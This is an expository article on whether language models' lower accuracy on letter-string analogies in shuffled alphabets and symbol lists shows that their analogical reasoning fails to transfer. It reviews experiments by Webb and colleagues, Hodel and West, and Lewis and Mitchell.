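# Do Language Models' Failures on Analogies in Unfamiliar Alphabets Show That Their Reasoning Does Not Transfer?

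## Letter-string analogies and unfamiliar alphabets

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver has to change a third string in the same way. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. Psychologists and computer scientists use such puzzles to study analogical reasoning, the ability to apply what one knows about one situation to another whose details differ but whose parts are related in the same way.

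Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did as well as college students on these puzzles or better. GPT-3 was tested zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or solved examples beyond the puzzle itself. Other researchers then kept the rules but changed the alphabet, either by shuffling the letters or by replacing them with Greek letters or an ordered list of keyboard symbols. The models often did worse on these versions, while people did about as well as before. Researchers disagree about what the drop in the models' performance means.

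### Where the puzzles come from

In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter (1984) proposed the task as a testing ground for a computer program that would make analogies the way people do. Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University who was then visiting MIT, had spent years looking for the smallest domain that kept the essentials of analogy. He compared this domain to the ideal gas in physics, which never occurs in the real world but isolates the properties one wants to study. He wrote that such a domain lets one test theories of analogy in "a pure, uncontaminated way".

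Letter-string analogies require little knowledge. A solver needs to know the order of the letters, understand "first", "last", "next" and "previous", and recognize groups such as k k or p q r s. The shapes of the letters are irrelevant, and Hofstadter's planned program could not even distinguish vowels from consonants. In a verbal analogy such as "body is to feet as table is to what?", by contrast, a wrong answer may only mean that the solver does not know much about tables. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, chose letter strings for this reason when they wanted one test for adults, children aged seven to nine and language models. Verbal analogies may contain words that children do not know, and picture puzzles made for children were too hard for the models of the time.

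Hofstadter also considered the objection that he was studying analogies within a single domain, when interesting ones usually cross from one domain to another. He replied that the essential thing is finding an abstract connection that nobody has pointed out, which can happen within the alphabet as well as between, say, medicine and warfare. So he kept to one alphabet and made its order part of the program's permanent knowledge. Later experiments vary the alphabet, which he held fixed.

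### One rule in three alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues wrote each of their puzzles three times, with the same rule and different characters. Their first puzzle looks like this:

| Alphabet | Example | To be changed | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b → a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β → α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
| Symbol list | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

The symbol list begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`, and the solver sees it before starting.

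Solving one of these analogies takes three steps. The solver first compares the two strings of the example and finds the rule, which is to keep the first item and replace the last with the item that follows it in the alphabet. The solver then has to know or look up what comes after h, η or `$`. Finally, the solver applies the rule by copying the first item and writing the new one in the right place. The second step takes no effort in the Latin version, because anyone who can read knows the order by heart. Nobody has memorized the order of the symbols, so the solver has to find `$` in the list and read the item after it.

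The order already matters in the first part. Someone who ignores the symbol list can see only that `%` has replaced `@`. The only rule they can infer is "replace the last symbol with `%`", which gives the answer `~ %`. Hofstadter described the same effect within the ordinary alphabet. When c changes to d, people see a step to the next letter. If c changed to some letter far away, they would see no connection between the two and could only describe the change literally. A solver who has not taken in the order of a new alphabet sees every change this way.

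### Transformations and generalizations

Most experiments on language models draw on puzzles that Webb and colleagues built from six transformations. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same six transformations when they adapted the puzzles to shuffled alphabets.

| Transformation | Example | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|
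| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | order |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e | order |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e | order |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | sameness |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e | order |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | order (position alone works only by luck) |

Five of the six are order rules, which nobody can apply without knowing the order of the alphabet. The sixth, removing a repeated letter, is a sameness rule. Applying it only requires noticing that two neighbouring letters are the same and dropping one, which a person could do in a script they had never seen.

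Sorting is the doubtful case, because a solver might ignore the alphabet and copy the swap from the example, where the second and fourth letters have traded places. Webb and colleagues chose the misplaced letters separately for the two strings, so copying works only when the same positions are swapped in both. Five letters give ten possible pairs, so if every pair is equally likely, this happens about one time in ten. The position of the repeated letter in sameness problems was also chosen separately for each string, so "delete the third letter" fails when the repeated letter is in a different position.

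The order rules also differ in how many letters the solver has to look up in a new alphabet. Once the solver has the rule, successor, predecessor and extension problems only require finding one new letter. To fix or sort a sequence, the solver has to check several letters against the list to find the wrong one.

Stevenson and colleagues used a simpler set of rules that children could manage: the next letter, the letter two places on, the previous letter, and repetition, as in c d → c d d. Repetition is again a sameness rule, as they point out, because one can double a character without knowing its alphabet. Some of their puzzles mix the two kinds of rule. In d e → d f f, the solver needs to know the alphabet's order to get from e to f, but not to double the f.

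Hofstadter drew the distinction in 1984 under other names. He separated copy-groups (k k, a a a) from successor-groups (p q r s), and he noted that anyone can see the symmetry of a b a, but only someone who knows that a and z are at opposite ends of the alphabet can see the symmetry of a b c x y z.

Webb and colleagues made their puzzles harder by adding generalizations. A generalization is an extra difference between the example and the string to be changed, so that the solver has to stretch the rule to make it fit. A zero-generalization problem has none: the same rule applies to other letters, as in a b c d → a b c e with i j k l. For that same example, the six generalizations give these strings to change:

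- numbers in place of letters: 1 2 3 4
- groups in place of single letters: i i j j k k l l
- a longer string: i j k l m n o p
- reversed order: l k j i
- an x after every letter: i x j x k x l x
- a larger interval, where the string moves through the alphabet in steps of two: i k m o

Puzzles can combine up to three of these. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's examples, a b c becomes a b d, and the solver has to make the same change to l l x k k x j j x i i x. This puzzle combines grouping, reversal and distracting x's. Webb and colleagues also wrote some puzzles that apply a letter change to words. For example, applying a b c → a b d to "cold cool warm" changes "warm" to "hot". Lewis and Mitchell left those puzzles out.

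A generalization changes the string but keeps the alphabetical order, whereas a new alphabet changes that order, or the characters themselves, and can leave the rule as simple as before.

### More than one defensible answer

In one puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. A solver can answer i j k m, by moving the last letter on by one, or i j k e, by replacing the last letter with e. Both answers fit because the puzzle gives an example of the change without stating the rule. Hofstadter left the rule out on purpose, because he wanted to study how solvers find it.

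When he asked people what p q r becomes if a b c becomes a b d, most answered p q s, quickly and with confidence. A few said p q d, and fewer said p q r, presumably on the rule "change every c to d", which leaves a string without a c unchanged. For p q r s, he listed answers in order, from p q r t at the top to a b d at the bottom, which a solver gets by ignoring the string and copying the result of the example.

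Hofstadter doubted that any fixed rule, however elaborate, could always pick the best answer. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then r q p might become s q p, because r is the latest of the three letters in the alphabet and moves forward to s. It might also become r q o, because p is the rightmost letter and the string runs backwards through the alphabet, so p moves back to o. Hofstadter called such choices delicate and subjective.

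Experimenters still need an answer key to score responses. Webb and colleagues used their own judgment of which answer reflected abstract analogical reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell adopted the same key, noting that people generally agree on such problems. Stevenson and colleagues treated the answer people tend to prefer as correct, but acknowledged that the literal answer, which changes g h to g c in the Latin puzzle above, could also count as correct. Accuracy in this literature therefore measures how often a model gives the usual human answer, so a model that answers i j k e is marked wrong even though it has applied a coherent rule.

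### Tokens, and where the order comes from

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. The model therefore does not receive letters one at a time, as a reader does. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and spaces affect how the text is split. The word "red" with a space before it may have a different code from "red" without one.

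In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain why engineers split text into pieces that can be smaller than words. Languages keep gaining words, so a model that stored only whole words would always lack some, whereas a model that stores smaller pieces can build new words from them. The usual method chooses the pieces by how often letters occur together in ordinary text. This suits English prose but was not designed for puzzles, and a model may receive "a b c d" as a different set of units from "abcd". The method may also split a run of punctuation marks at points unrelated to the puzzle.

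A language model can get the order of an alphabet from its training or from the prompt, the text that the user supplies with the question. A model trained on a large share of the internet has seen the sequence a b c d many times, so it can continue from h to i without looking up the order. If the prompt contains a new alphabet, the model has to find the correct neighbouring letter there while it is answering.

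The unfamiliar alphabets differ in how they relate to the order a model has already learned. For Greek, the learned order is correct if the model knows it, and Stevenson and colleagues checked that their models could list the Greek letters by name before testing them on the alphabet. For a symbol list, there is almost no learned order to help or hinder the model. For a shuffled alphabet, the model has learned an order that is partly wrong.

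One of Lewis and Mitchell's prompts gives an alphabet in which b and u have traded places, so that it begins a u c d and later runs s t b v. The solver has to replace the last letter of i j k l with the next one, and the answer is i j k m in either alphabet. The new order would matter for r s t, which should become r s b, whereas a solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write r s u. When an experimenter moves only a few letters, a solver can ignore the new order and still get many of the puzzles right.

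### Near and far transfer

In psychology, transfer means applying what someone has learned in one setting to another. Transfer is near when the new material resembles the original and far when the two share only abstract relations. Stevenson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an iceberg. Shape alone is enough to see that a pyramid is like an iceberg, but seeing that consciousness is like an iceberg requires the idea that most of it is hidden. In their experiment, the Greek alphabet represents near transfer and the symbol list represents far transfer.

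These labels are imprecise. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of research on far transfer had been inconclusive because researchers had failed to specify what the distance consisted of. They proposed nine dimensions along which two settings can differ, and they thought it misguided to look for one overall measure of how well people transfer. The Greek puzzles have the same problem. Stevenson and colleagues called Greek "near" because its letters look somewhat like Latin ones and were otherwise unfamiliar to the children. For a model that can already recite the Greek alphabet, Greek is near because the order of its letters is familiar. Moving from Greek to symbols removes that familiar order, which the children never had.

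When a model solves a puzzle in the Latin alphabet but misses the same puzzle in a shuffled alphabet or in symbols, its reasoning may have failed to transfer to the new material. Or the reasoning may have transferred while another step failed, such as reading the new order or splitting the text into tokens.

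## What a fall in accuracy can and cannot show

The inference from a lower score to reasoning that does not transfer has four premises:

1. The puzzle in the familiar alphabet and the puzzle in the new one require the same abstract rule.
2. The new version makes no other demand that people meet and the model does not.
3. A solver with a transferable rule would score about the same on both versions.
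4. The model scores lower on the new version.

If all four hold, the model must have solved the familiar puzzles without a transferable rule. Lewis and Mitchell reason this way. They expect a model with robust abstract reasoning to score about the same on the original puzzles and the variants, and a model that relies on shortcuts or similar training material to score much lower on the variants. Only the lower score is measured, and the rest are assumptions about puzzles and solvers. Researchers disagree most about whether the new alphabet places other demands on the solver.

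### Counterfactual tasks

The argument applies a general method that Wu, Qiu and colleagues set out for language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They take a task that models do well and change one of its conventions, so that the procedure stays the same but the answers differ. They call the result a counterfactual task. In one of their examples, addition, 35 + 27 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine. Anyone who knows how to add and carry can solve both problems, but remembered base-ten sums don't help with the base-nine one.

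In their notation, a task is a function f<sub>w</sub> that turns an input x into an output under a set of conditions w. The experimenter keeps f and changes w. In a shuffled alphabet, for example, f is still "replace the last letter with the next one", but w, the order of the letters, is different. A model should do about as well under the new conditions if it has learned f in general, and worse if it has learned f only for the usual conditions.

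The new conditions only need to be rarer in the model's training text than the usual ones. They should also keep the task equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. Wu and colleagues concede that base eleven requires an extra digit, that sums in base nine have more digits on average, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

A model might also ignore the new convention. Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check to detect this, a simpler question whose answer differs between the two conventions. For base nine, they ask which number comes after a given one (10 comes after 8). For new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell ask for the letter before or after a given letter. A model that passes has understood the convention well enough to take one step, but it may still fail when it has to find a rule, take the step and write out a whole string. Wu and colleagues chose their checks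 by intuition, and they admit that some of them rely on the ability being tested.

Researchers still compare models on familiar and altered problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for instance, includes problems that look like riddles but contain no trick.

### The rule that the puzzle requires

The rule "replace the last letter with the next one" solves the puzzle in any alphabet, but a solver may get the right answer in the familiar alphabet without using it. A model that has read many such puzzles could change i j k l to i j k m because the answer resembles what it has read, without having a general rule for ordered lists. For this reason, Hodel and West (2024) object in *Response* to calling the original GPT-3 test zero-shot. Web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, and few researchers can inspect GPT-3's training data. If the model relied on resemblance, the fall in accuracy in the new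 alphabet only revealed that its high score in the ordinary one was never evidence of a rule.

A shuffled alphabet, like a symbol list, can also make the literal rule more attractive. Hodel and West use a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. Replacing the last letter of x y l k with the next letter in that alphabet gives x y l w, which looks like "replace the last letter with w" to anyone who has not checked the order.

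### Auxiliary task demands

When a young child fails a test, psychologists often have to ask whether the child lacks the ability they are studying. The child may instead have misunderstood the question, lost track of information or been unable to hold back a tempting response. Hu and Frank (2024) raise the same concern about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they look towards objects that they hear named, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

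Removing such a demand differs from making the test easier. Hu and Frank explain that in an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while word problems add a demand for reading. A test without the reading measures arithmetic more purely, even if its sums are hard.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) use this idea to defend their original claim. They argue that a solver working with a shuffled alphabet must convert letters into positions, which requires counting the items in a list, and that language models count badly. They regard counting as a separate ability that prepares the material for analogical reasoning, and they tested this claim by letting GPT-4 run code. They see no reason to expect abilities that occur together in people to occur together in machines with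 a very different origin.

Their argument fits some puzzles better than others. A solver can find what follows r in Hodel and West's alphabet without counting, by locating r and reading the next letter. Counting matters more when the rule is to move two places, because the solver has to work out the size of the step from the example and reproduce it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that people also have to keep track of steps, but that this may be easy for them because they can look back at the alphabet while they work. The same demand can be hard for a model, so steady human scores cannot show that a puzzle makes no extra demand on a model.

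Besides demands of this kind, Millière and Rathkopf discuss two other reasons a model can fail at something it is able to do. One is too little computation. A student who cannot do a sum in their head may manage it on paper, and a language model may likewise need to write intermediate steps. Several of the alphabet experiments did not allow this. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, and Hodel and West to twenty. Lewis and Mitchell left written reasoning for later work because they wanted to check published claims about simple prompts.

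The other is interference, in which a model has a sound mechanism but a competing process disrupts it. A bilingual child, for example, may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. Similarly, the memorized order of the ordinary alphabet could intrude and lead a model that can read the new list to still write s after r.

Small differences in procedure can also make the comparison uneven. Stevenson and colleagues showed people the Greek characters but gave the models the letters' names, such as "alpha" and "beta". They also gave the models a worked example that people did not receive, which may have helped the models.

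### What belongs to the reasoning

The defence needs limits because someone can always propose one more hidden demand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can never rule out a better prompt that would close the gap, though they think such a prompt is unlikely. An appeal to auxiliary demands is credible when its proponent names the demand and predicts what will happen once an experimenter removes it.

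A deeper disagreement is about which steps are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues treat finding a letter's position as preparation. Stevenson and colleagues think the abstraction that should transfer to new material is the idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence, with a previous and a next item. Reading the list is therefore auxiliary if the capacity being tested is seeing how two strings are related, but it is nearly all of what is being tested if the capacity is applying "next" to any ordered list.

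Millière and Rathkopf suggest a causal test, under which a demand is auxiliary for a system if the failure comes from parts that do not produce its success in normal circumstances. The test helps only when researchers know what produced the success. If a model solved the ordinary puzzles from memory, its lack of a general rule would also lie outside the parts that produced its success, and researchers using the test would blame an auxiliary demand for the failure that critics have in mind. Millière and Rathkopf say that the most direct way to identify auxiliary factors is to look inside the model.

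Researchers also disagree about solvers that translate the new puzzle into a familiar one. Every shuffled-alphabet puzzle has an exact counterpart in the ordinary alphabet. In Hodel and West's alphabet, the letters t n j r occupy places 9 to 12, as i j k l do in the ordinary one. A solver can translate t n j r into i j k l, answer i j k m, and translate back to get t n j q.

Wu and colleagues discuss a similar detour in music, where a player recalls a tune in its usual key and then transposes it. The extra step makes the changed task harder, but they suggest that relying on it may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. Webb and colleagues view translation more favourably, arguing that people also solve unfamiliar problems by mapping them onto familiar ones, and that this is the basic role of analogy in problem solving. Translation does take some abstraction, since the solver must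 recognize that the two alphabets correspond by position, but it does not show that the solver could apply the rule directly.

### Whether a solver with the rule would score the same

Having a rule and getting the right answer are different things, even without any bias in the test. Suppose that a solver finds the rule with probability r, that each lookup in the alphabet succeeds independently with probability p, and that nothing else goes wrong. A puzzle with k lookups then comes out right with probability

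r × p<sup>k</sup>

In the ordinary alphabet, p is close to 1. If it drops to 0.9 in a new alphabet, accuracy falls to 81% of its former level on puzzles with two lookups and to 53% on puzzles with six, even though the solver finds the rule as often as before. Equal scores in the two alphabets therefore require nearly perfect lookups as well as a transferable rule. For the same reason, a model can do well on a comprehension check with one lookup and still lose many points on a longer puzzle.

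Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people, who they think might do worse on counterfactual tasks under time pressure but could adapt given enough time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to excuse such slips in people while counting them against models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of test, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

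The premise also treats transfer as all or nothing. Wu and colleagues instead place reasoning and reciting on a continuum. A model could use both a general rule that works unreliably and a memorized shortcut that works well. A fall in accuracy would then show that the shortcut had contributed to the original score, but not that the model lacked the rule.

### What the comparison with people adds

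Doing worse than people is not in itself evidence against reasoning. Hodel and West argue that adults would probably outperform children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that the children cannot reason about new problems. By the same logic, they argue, GPT-3's success in matching college students was not evidence for reasoning either.

They use human scores only to check that the altered puzzles are sound. If people's scores had also fallen sharply, the new versions might have been confusing or much harder. Steady human scores make that less likely. The argument about transfer depends on how each solver's score changes between alphabets, not on which solver scores higher.

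### Three different conclusions

Suppose that a model gets t n j r wrong in Hodel and West's alphabet. Discussions of such failures often run together three conclusions:

- **The model has no transferable rule.** It solved the ordinary puzzles from memory or by resemblance. In a new alphabet it should have trouble with every kind of rule, even "repeat the last letter".
- **The model has transferable rules for some relations but not for order.** It can double the last item of any string, but it has no general notion of "next" that it can apply to a list it has just received.
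- **The model finds the rule but fails in carrying it out.** It works out that the last letter moves on by one, then misreads the list and answers t n j a instead of t n j q.

Hodel and West come closest to the first, since they trace GPT-3's success to its training data. Stevenson and colleagues emphasize the difference between order and repetition, and Webb and colleagues argue that the models fail in execution. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) divides analogy into several processes and suggests that models have trouble with three of them: retrieving relevant knowledge, abstracting from it and re-representing the problem.

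Overall accuracy cannot show whether a model's reasoning transfers, because every wrong answer lowers it equally, whatever the cause. Problems that depend only on which letters are the same, and not on their order in the alphabet, can show whether the model has any transferable rule. For problems that do depend on order, testing separately whether the model can find the rule and whether it can look up letters in the alphabet can show which step fails. Asking the model to state its rule also helps, though it might state the right rule without having used it.

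### Rival explanations and their predictions

Each proposed cause of the fall predicts a pattern that an experimenter can look for:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized letter order | The model follows the ordinary alphabet instead of the new list | It fails on shuffled familiar letters with answers from the ordinary alphabet, such as s after r, but succeeds on sameness rules |
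| Tokenization | The text reaches the model in unhelpful pieces | Scores change with spacing or separators, even when the characters and their order stay the same |
| Unfamiliar symbols | The model handles the characters themselves badly | Sameness rules fail in symbols too, while shuffled Latin letters cause no loss |
| Counting | The model loses track of positions in the list | The loss grows with the interval and disappears when the model receives each letter's position |
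| No room for written reasoning | The model has to answer at once | The same model recovers when it can write out its steps, without other help |
| A different but valid answer | The model chooses another rule that fits the example | Errors follow that rule consistently and stop when the prompt states the intended one |

Success on sameness rules is consistent with both memorized order and poor counting, because neither matters when the solver only has to repeat a letter. Wrong answers on order rules are more informative, because a model that follows the ordinary alphabet writes s after r, whereas a model that miscounts should write a nearby letter in the new list, such as a.

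Symbol lists help to separate interference from unfamiliarity. `@` has no next item in the ordinary alphabet, so a model should do better with symbols than with shuffled letters if interference is the only cause of its errors, and worse if the cause is unfamiliar characters. Lewis and Mitchell also tested the effect of the characters alone in a separate set of puzzles, grids of digits with one entry missing. They replaced the digits with symbols and left out every grid whose rule depended on numerical order, so a fall in accuracy on the remaining grids could not come from failing to learn a new order.

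Several causes may also act together. If a model counts badly and has no room to write out its work, removing just one of these obstacles would restore only part of the lost accuracy. A partial recovery therefore supports the explanation being tested, but the remaining loss could come from another obstacle or from the lack of a transferable rule.

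## Experiments with shuffled alphabets and symbols on early GPT models

The dispute over unfamiliar alphabets began with experiments on models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, which are now several generations old. Later researchers reused the puzzles, prompts and answer keys from these experiments, so their studies have some of the same weaknesses.

### GPT-3 against 57 students

Webb and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on web text and then adjusted using people's judgments of its answers. They put each string in square brackets under the line "Let's try to complete the pattern" and left the last bracket open for the model to fill. For comparison, 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, solved one puzzle of each kind.

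GPT-3 did better than the students, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). At that ratio, if the students had solved half of a set of problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. Most of its lead came from zero-generalization problems. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success by about half and the students' by about a third. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do badly on the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.7.

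Webb and colleagues concluded from these puzzles and three other kinds of analogy that GPT-3 had a very general capacity to find relational patterns and apply them to new material. GPT-3 did well on puzzles that carry a letter change over to words, such as "cold cool warm", and they took this as a sign that it had an abstract notion of "next" that works for temperatures as well as letters. But GPT-3 could have learned from its training text that hot comes after warm, just as it learned that m comes after l. A shuffled alphabet tests that notion more strictly because GPT-3 can learn the order only from the prompt.

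Because GPT-3's scores were similar to the students', Webb and colleagues suggested that the model might have developed mechanisms like those behind human reasoning. Hodel and West offered another possible explanation, that people find complex puzzles hard and so may publish few solutions to them. A model that depended on published solutions would then also do worse on complex puzzles, even if it didn't reason as people do.

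Later comparisons did not reproduce GPT-3's lead over people. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with participants recruited online, GPT-3 scored about as it had before, but people did better than the UCLA students on zero-generalization problems and outscored the model. Hodel and West's students also did slightly better than those at UCLA. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, gave the same puzzles to Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download. Mixtral did not surpass people on letter strings, although the replication confirmed the original findings on two other kinds of analogy.

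### One shuffled alphabet and a larger interval

Hodel and West published their first results in August 2023. They put the 26 letters in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and gave GPT-3 the full list in a sentence before each puzzle. Only x and o were followed by the same letters as in the ordinary alphabet, y and p, so a solver who relied on the ordinary alphabet to find the next letter would nearly always be wrong.

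When the list is in the prompt, a solver can answer some puzzles by copying from it. To extend t n j r by one letter, a solver can find that run in the list and copy it along with the next letter, q. Hodel and West wanted to rule out such copying, so they raised the interval from one to two. x y l k then becomes x y l k b, and t n j r has to become t n j r a, skipping q.

They made this change in two ways:

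- In extension, successor and predecessor problems, only the new letter is two places away. In the ordinary alphabet, a b c d becomes a b c f, so i j k l becomes i j k n.
- In the other three transformations, the whole string moves in steps of two. Removing a repeated letter, for example, turns a c e g i i into a c e g i.

The example and the string to be changed always had the same interval, so these still count as zero-generalization problems.

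GPT-3 received 50 problems of each type. Hodel and West later added a human experiment. In it, 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington each solved 18 problems, one of each type in each of three settings: the original puzzles, the ordinary alphabet with an interval of two, and the shuffled alphabet with an interval of two. The students first saw an extra example that introduced the shuffled alphabet. Webb had objected before the experiment that people would probably find the altered puzzles much harder too, but the students' accuracy was similar in all three settings.

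With the shuffled alphabet and the larger interval, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 0.1, or fewer than five correct answers out of 50, on the successor, predecessor, sequence-extension and sequence-fixing problems. On removing a repeated letter and on sorting, it scored about as well as Webb and colleagues had reported for the original puzzles. Hodel and West suggest that these two were easier because they only require deleting or rearranging letters already in the string, not finding a new one in the alphabet.

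The result for repeated letters matters because it came from the same alphabet and the same prompt as the failures. GPT-3 could evidently process strings of shuffled letters, find a change in an example and make it in another string. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had no transferable rule, though it is evidence only for a rule about whether letters are the same.

The sorting result is weaker evidence because a solver can sometimes swap the right two letters by luck. Hodel and West's account of sorting is also unclear. Their text groups it with the repeated-letter problems, but a caption in the 2024 version says accuracy declined significantly on everything except removing a repeated letter.

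### Separating the alphabet from the interval

Hodel and West's best-known result comes from a condition that differs from the original puzzles in both the alphabet and the interval. They also changed each one separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | The original puzzles | About 0.3 on extension and below 0.2 on predecessor |
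| Shuffled alphabet | Better than with an interval of two, but worse than on the original puzzles | Below 0.1 on extension, successor, predecessor and fixing |

Much of the drop in GPT-3's accuracy came from the larger interval alone. In the ordinary alphabet, the larger interval reduced accuracy to about 0.3 on extension problems and below 0.2 on predecessor problems, so shuffling the letters as well could not lower it by more than those amounts.

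In a further test, Hodel and West kept the ordinary alphabet and raised the interval to five. GPT-3 then scored above 0.1 only on problems that required removing a repeated letter, and its scores resembled those for the shuffled alphabet with an interval of two. A model could therefore fail on nearly every rule that depends on letter order, even in a familiar alphabet.

This is consistent with Hodel and West's view that GPT-3's success comes from its training data, since a model that had learned to continue familiar sequences would do badly on any unusual step, whatever the alphabet. But if the difficulty lies in taking a step of two or five, the low scores in the headline condition are poor evidence about unfamiliar alphabets. Hodel and West did not test people on the interval of five, so it is also unclear how much harder that version is for a solver who has a general rule. Hofstadter had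 observed that people stop seeing a change of letter as a step in the alphabet when the two letters are far apart.

Using a shuffled alphabet with an interval of one isolates the effect of the alphabet, but Hodel and West treated this combination as a side check and reported it briefly. GPT-3 did worse than on the original puzzles, and in the text they single out predecessor problems as the weakest relative to the original scores. However, the caption to the same results implies that accuracy was 0.2 or lower on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, the two types that had held up with the larger interval. They do not explain this reversal. The caption may contain a mistake, because removing a repeated letter follows the same rule at either interval.

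They could largely dismiss the wording of the prompt as a possible cause. They added the sentence "Use this fictional alphabet" to puzzles with an interval of two but kept the letters in their usual order. Accuracy was the same or higher on every puzzle type except successor and removing a repeated letter.

### Moving two to twenty letters

Lewis and Mitchell dealt with both weaknesses of this design, the single alphabet and the changed interval. They first reported their experiment in a conference paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), and then extended it for a journal. Their zero-generalization problems keep the interval at one, so only the alphabet changes. They made seven alphabets at each of four levels of shuffling, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen letters. For every alphabet they wrote ten problems for each of the six transformations,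 or 7 × 10 × 6 = 420 problems at each level. They wrote another 420 for the ordinary alphabet.

Moving two letters leaves most of the alphabet as it was. The conference paper gives the number of neighbouring pairs that include at least one moved letter, out of the 175 pairs in each set of seven alphabets:

| Letters moved | Pairs that include a moved letter | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 16% |
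| 5 | 62 | 35% |
| 10 | 111 | 63% |
| 20 | 164 | 94% |

A solver who ignored the new order and used the ordinary alphabet would still find the right next letter about 84% of the time when two letters were moved, but hardly ever when twenty were. The two-letter alphabets are therefore a weak test of whether a solver can follow a new order. The twenty-letter alphabets are close to the ones Hodel and West used.

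Lewis and Mitchell gave the problems to the same version of GPT-3 and to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the models to always give their most probable answer. Every puzzle, including those in the ordinary alphabet, came with the sentence about a fictional alphabet and a list of the letters, so the wording could not explain a difference in performance between alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt modelled on the instructions for people, with a solved example in a slightly altered alphabet. All three models did better with Hodel and West's plainer prompt, and Lewis and Mitchell used that one. This partly answers the complaint that people had received an example and the models had not.

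The conference paper had 136 human participants, and the journal version added more for a total of 263. Each solved 14 problems and received seven dollars. Participants also answered two attention-check questions, and the researchers rejected the answers of four people who failed them.

The mean accuracies over all alphabets were as follows:

| Solver | No generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
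| People | 0.754 | 0.358 | 0.317 | 0.260 |
| GPT-3 | 0.488 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.160 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.452 | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.195 |

On problems without generalization, the gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 0.734 to 0.773 for people and 0.467 to 0.509 for GPT-3, the best of the models.

These means are not evidence that a new alphabet lowers accuracy, however, because they pool the ordinary alphabet with the altered ones. A model that solved 45% of the problems in every alphabet would have a mean of 0.45 and no trouble with transfer. Lewis and Mitchell's separate plots for each alphabet do show a drop for the models. People's accuracy stays roughly level across the ordinary alphabet, even the most heavily shuffled ones, and the symbol lists. The models do worse in the shuffled alphabets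 than in the ordinary one, and their accuracy drops sharply again on symbols. The interval was one throughout, so changing the alphabet was enough to lower the models' scores.

People did clearly better than the models on most of the six transformations, but the models did about as well as people on extending a sequence, and GPT-3 did about as well on removing a repeated letter. The result for repeated letters agrees with Hodel and West's finding for the sameness rule. The result for extension seems surprising, because extension is an order rule and GPT-3 had scored below 0.1 on it in Hodel and West's altered puzzles. The models were probably copying from the prompt, which Hodel and West had tried to prevent. With an interval of one, the extended string usually appears as an unbroken run in the list at the top of the prompt, so the model only has to continue it. In a successor problem, the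 model has to leave out the last letter of the run and write the following one in its place.

GPT-3 had a higher mean accuracy than GPT-4, which was newer and in most respects more capable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the original puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that this may be because OpenAI had trained the newer models to do more than complete text, while the test requires them to complete a text that ends with an open bracket. If so, the test's format caused some of the models' errors, but the format was the same for every alphabet, so it cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell when the alphabet changed.

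### Symbol lists

Accuracy fell most on the symbol problems, which also had the least data. Lewis and Mitchell made two lists of ten symbols and wrote ten successor and ten predecessor problems for each, for a total of 40 symbol problems without generalization. If a model solves about half the problems, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 problems, compared with about 5 points for the 420 problems in each group of letter alphabets.

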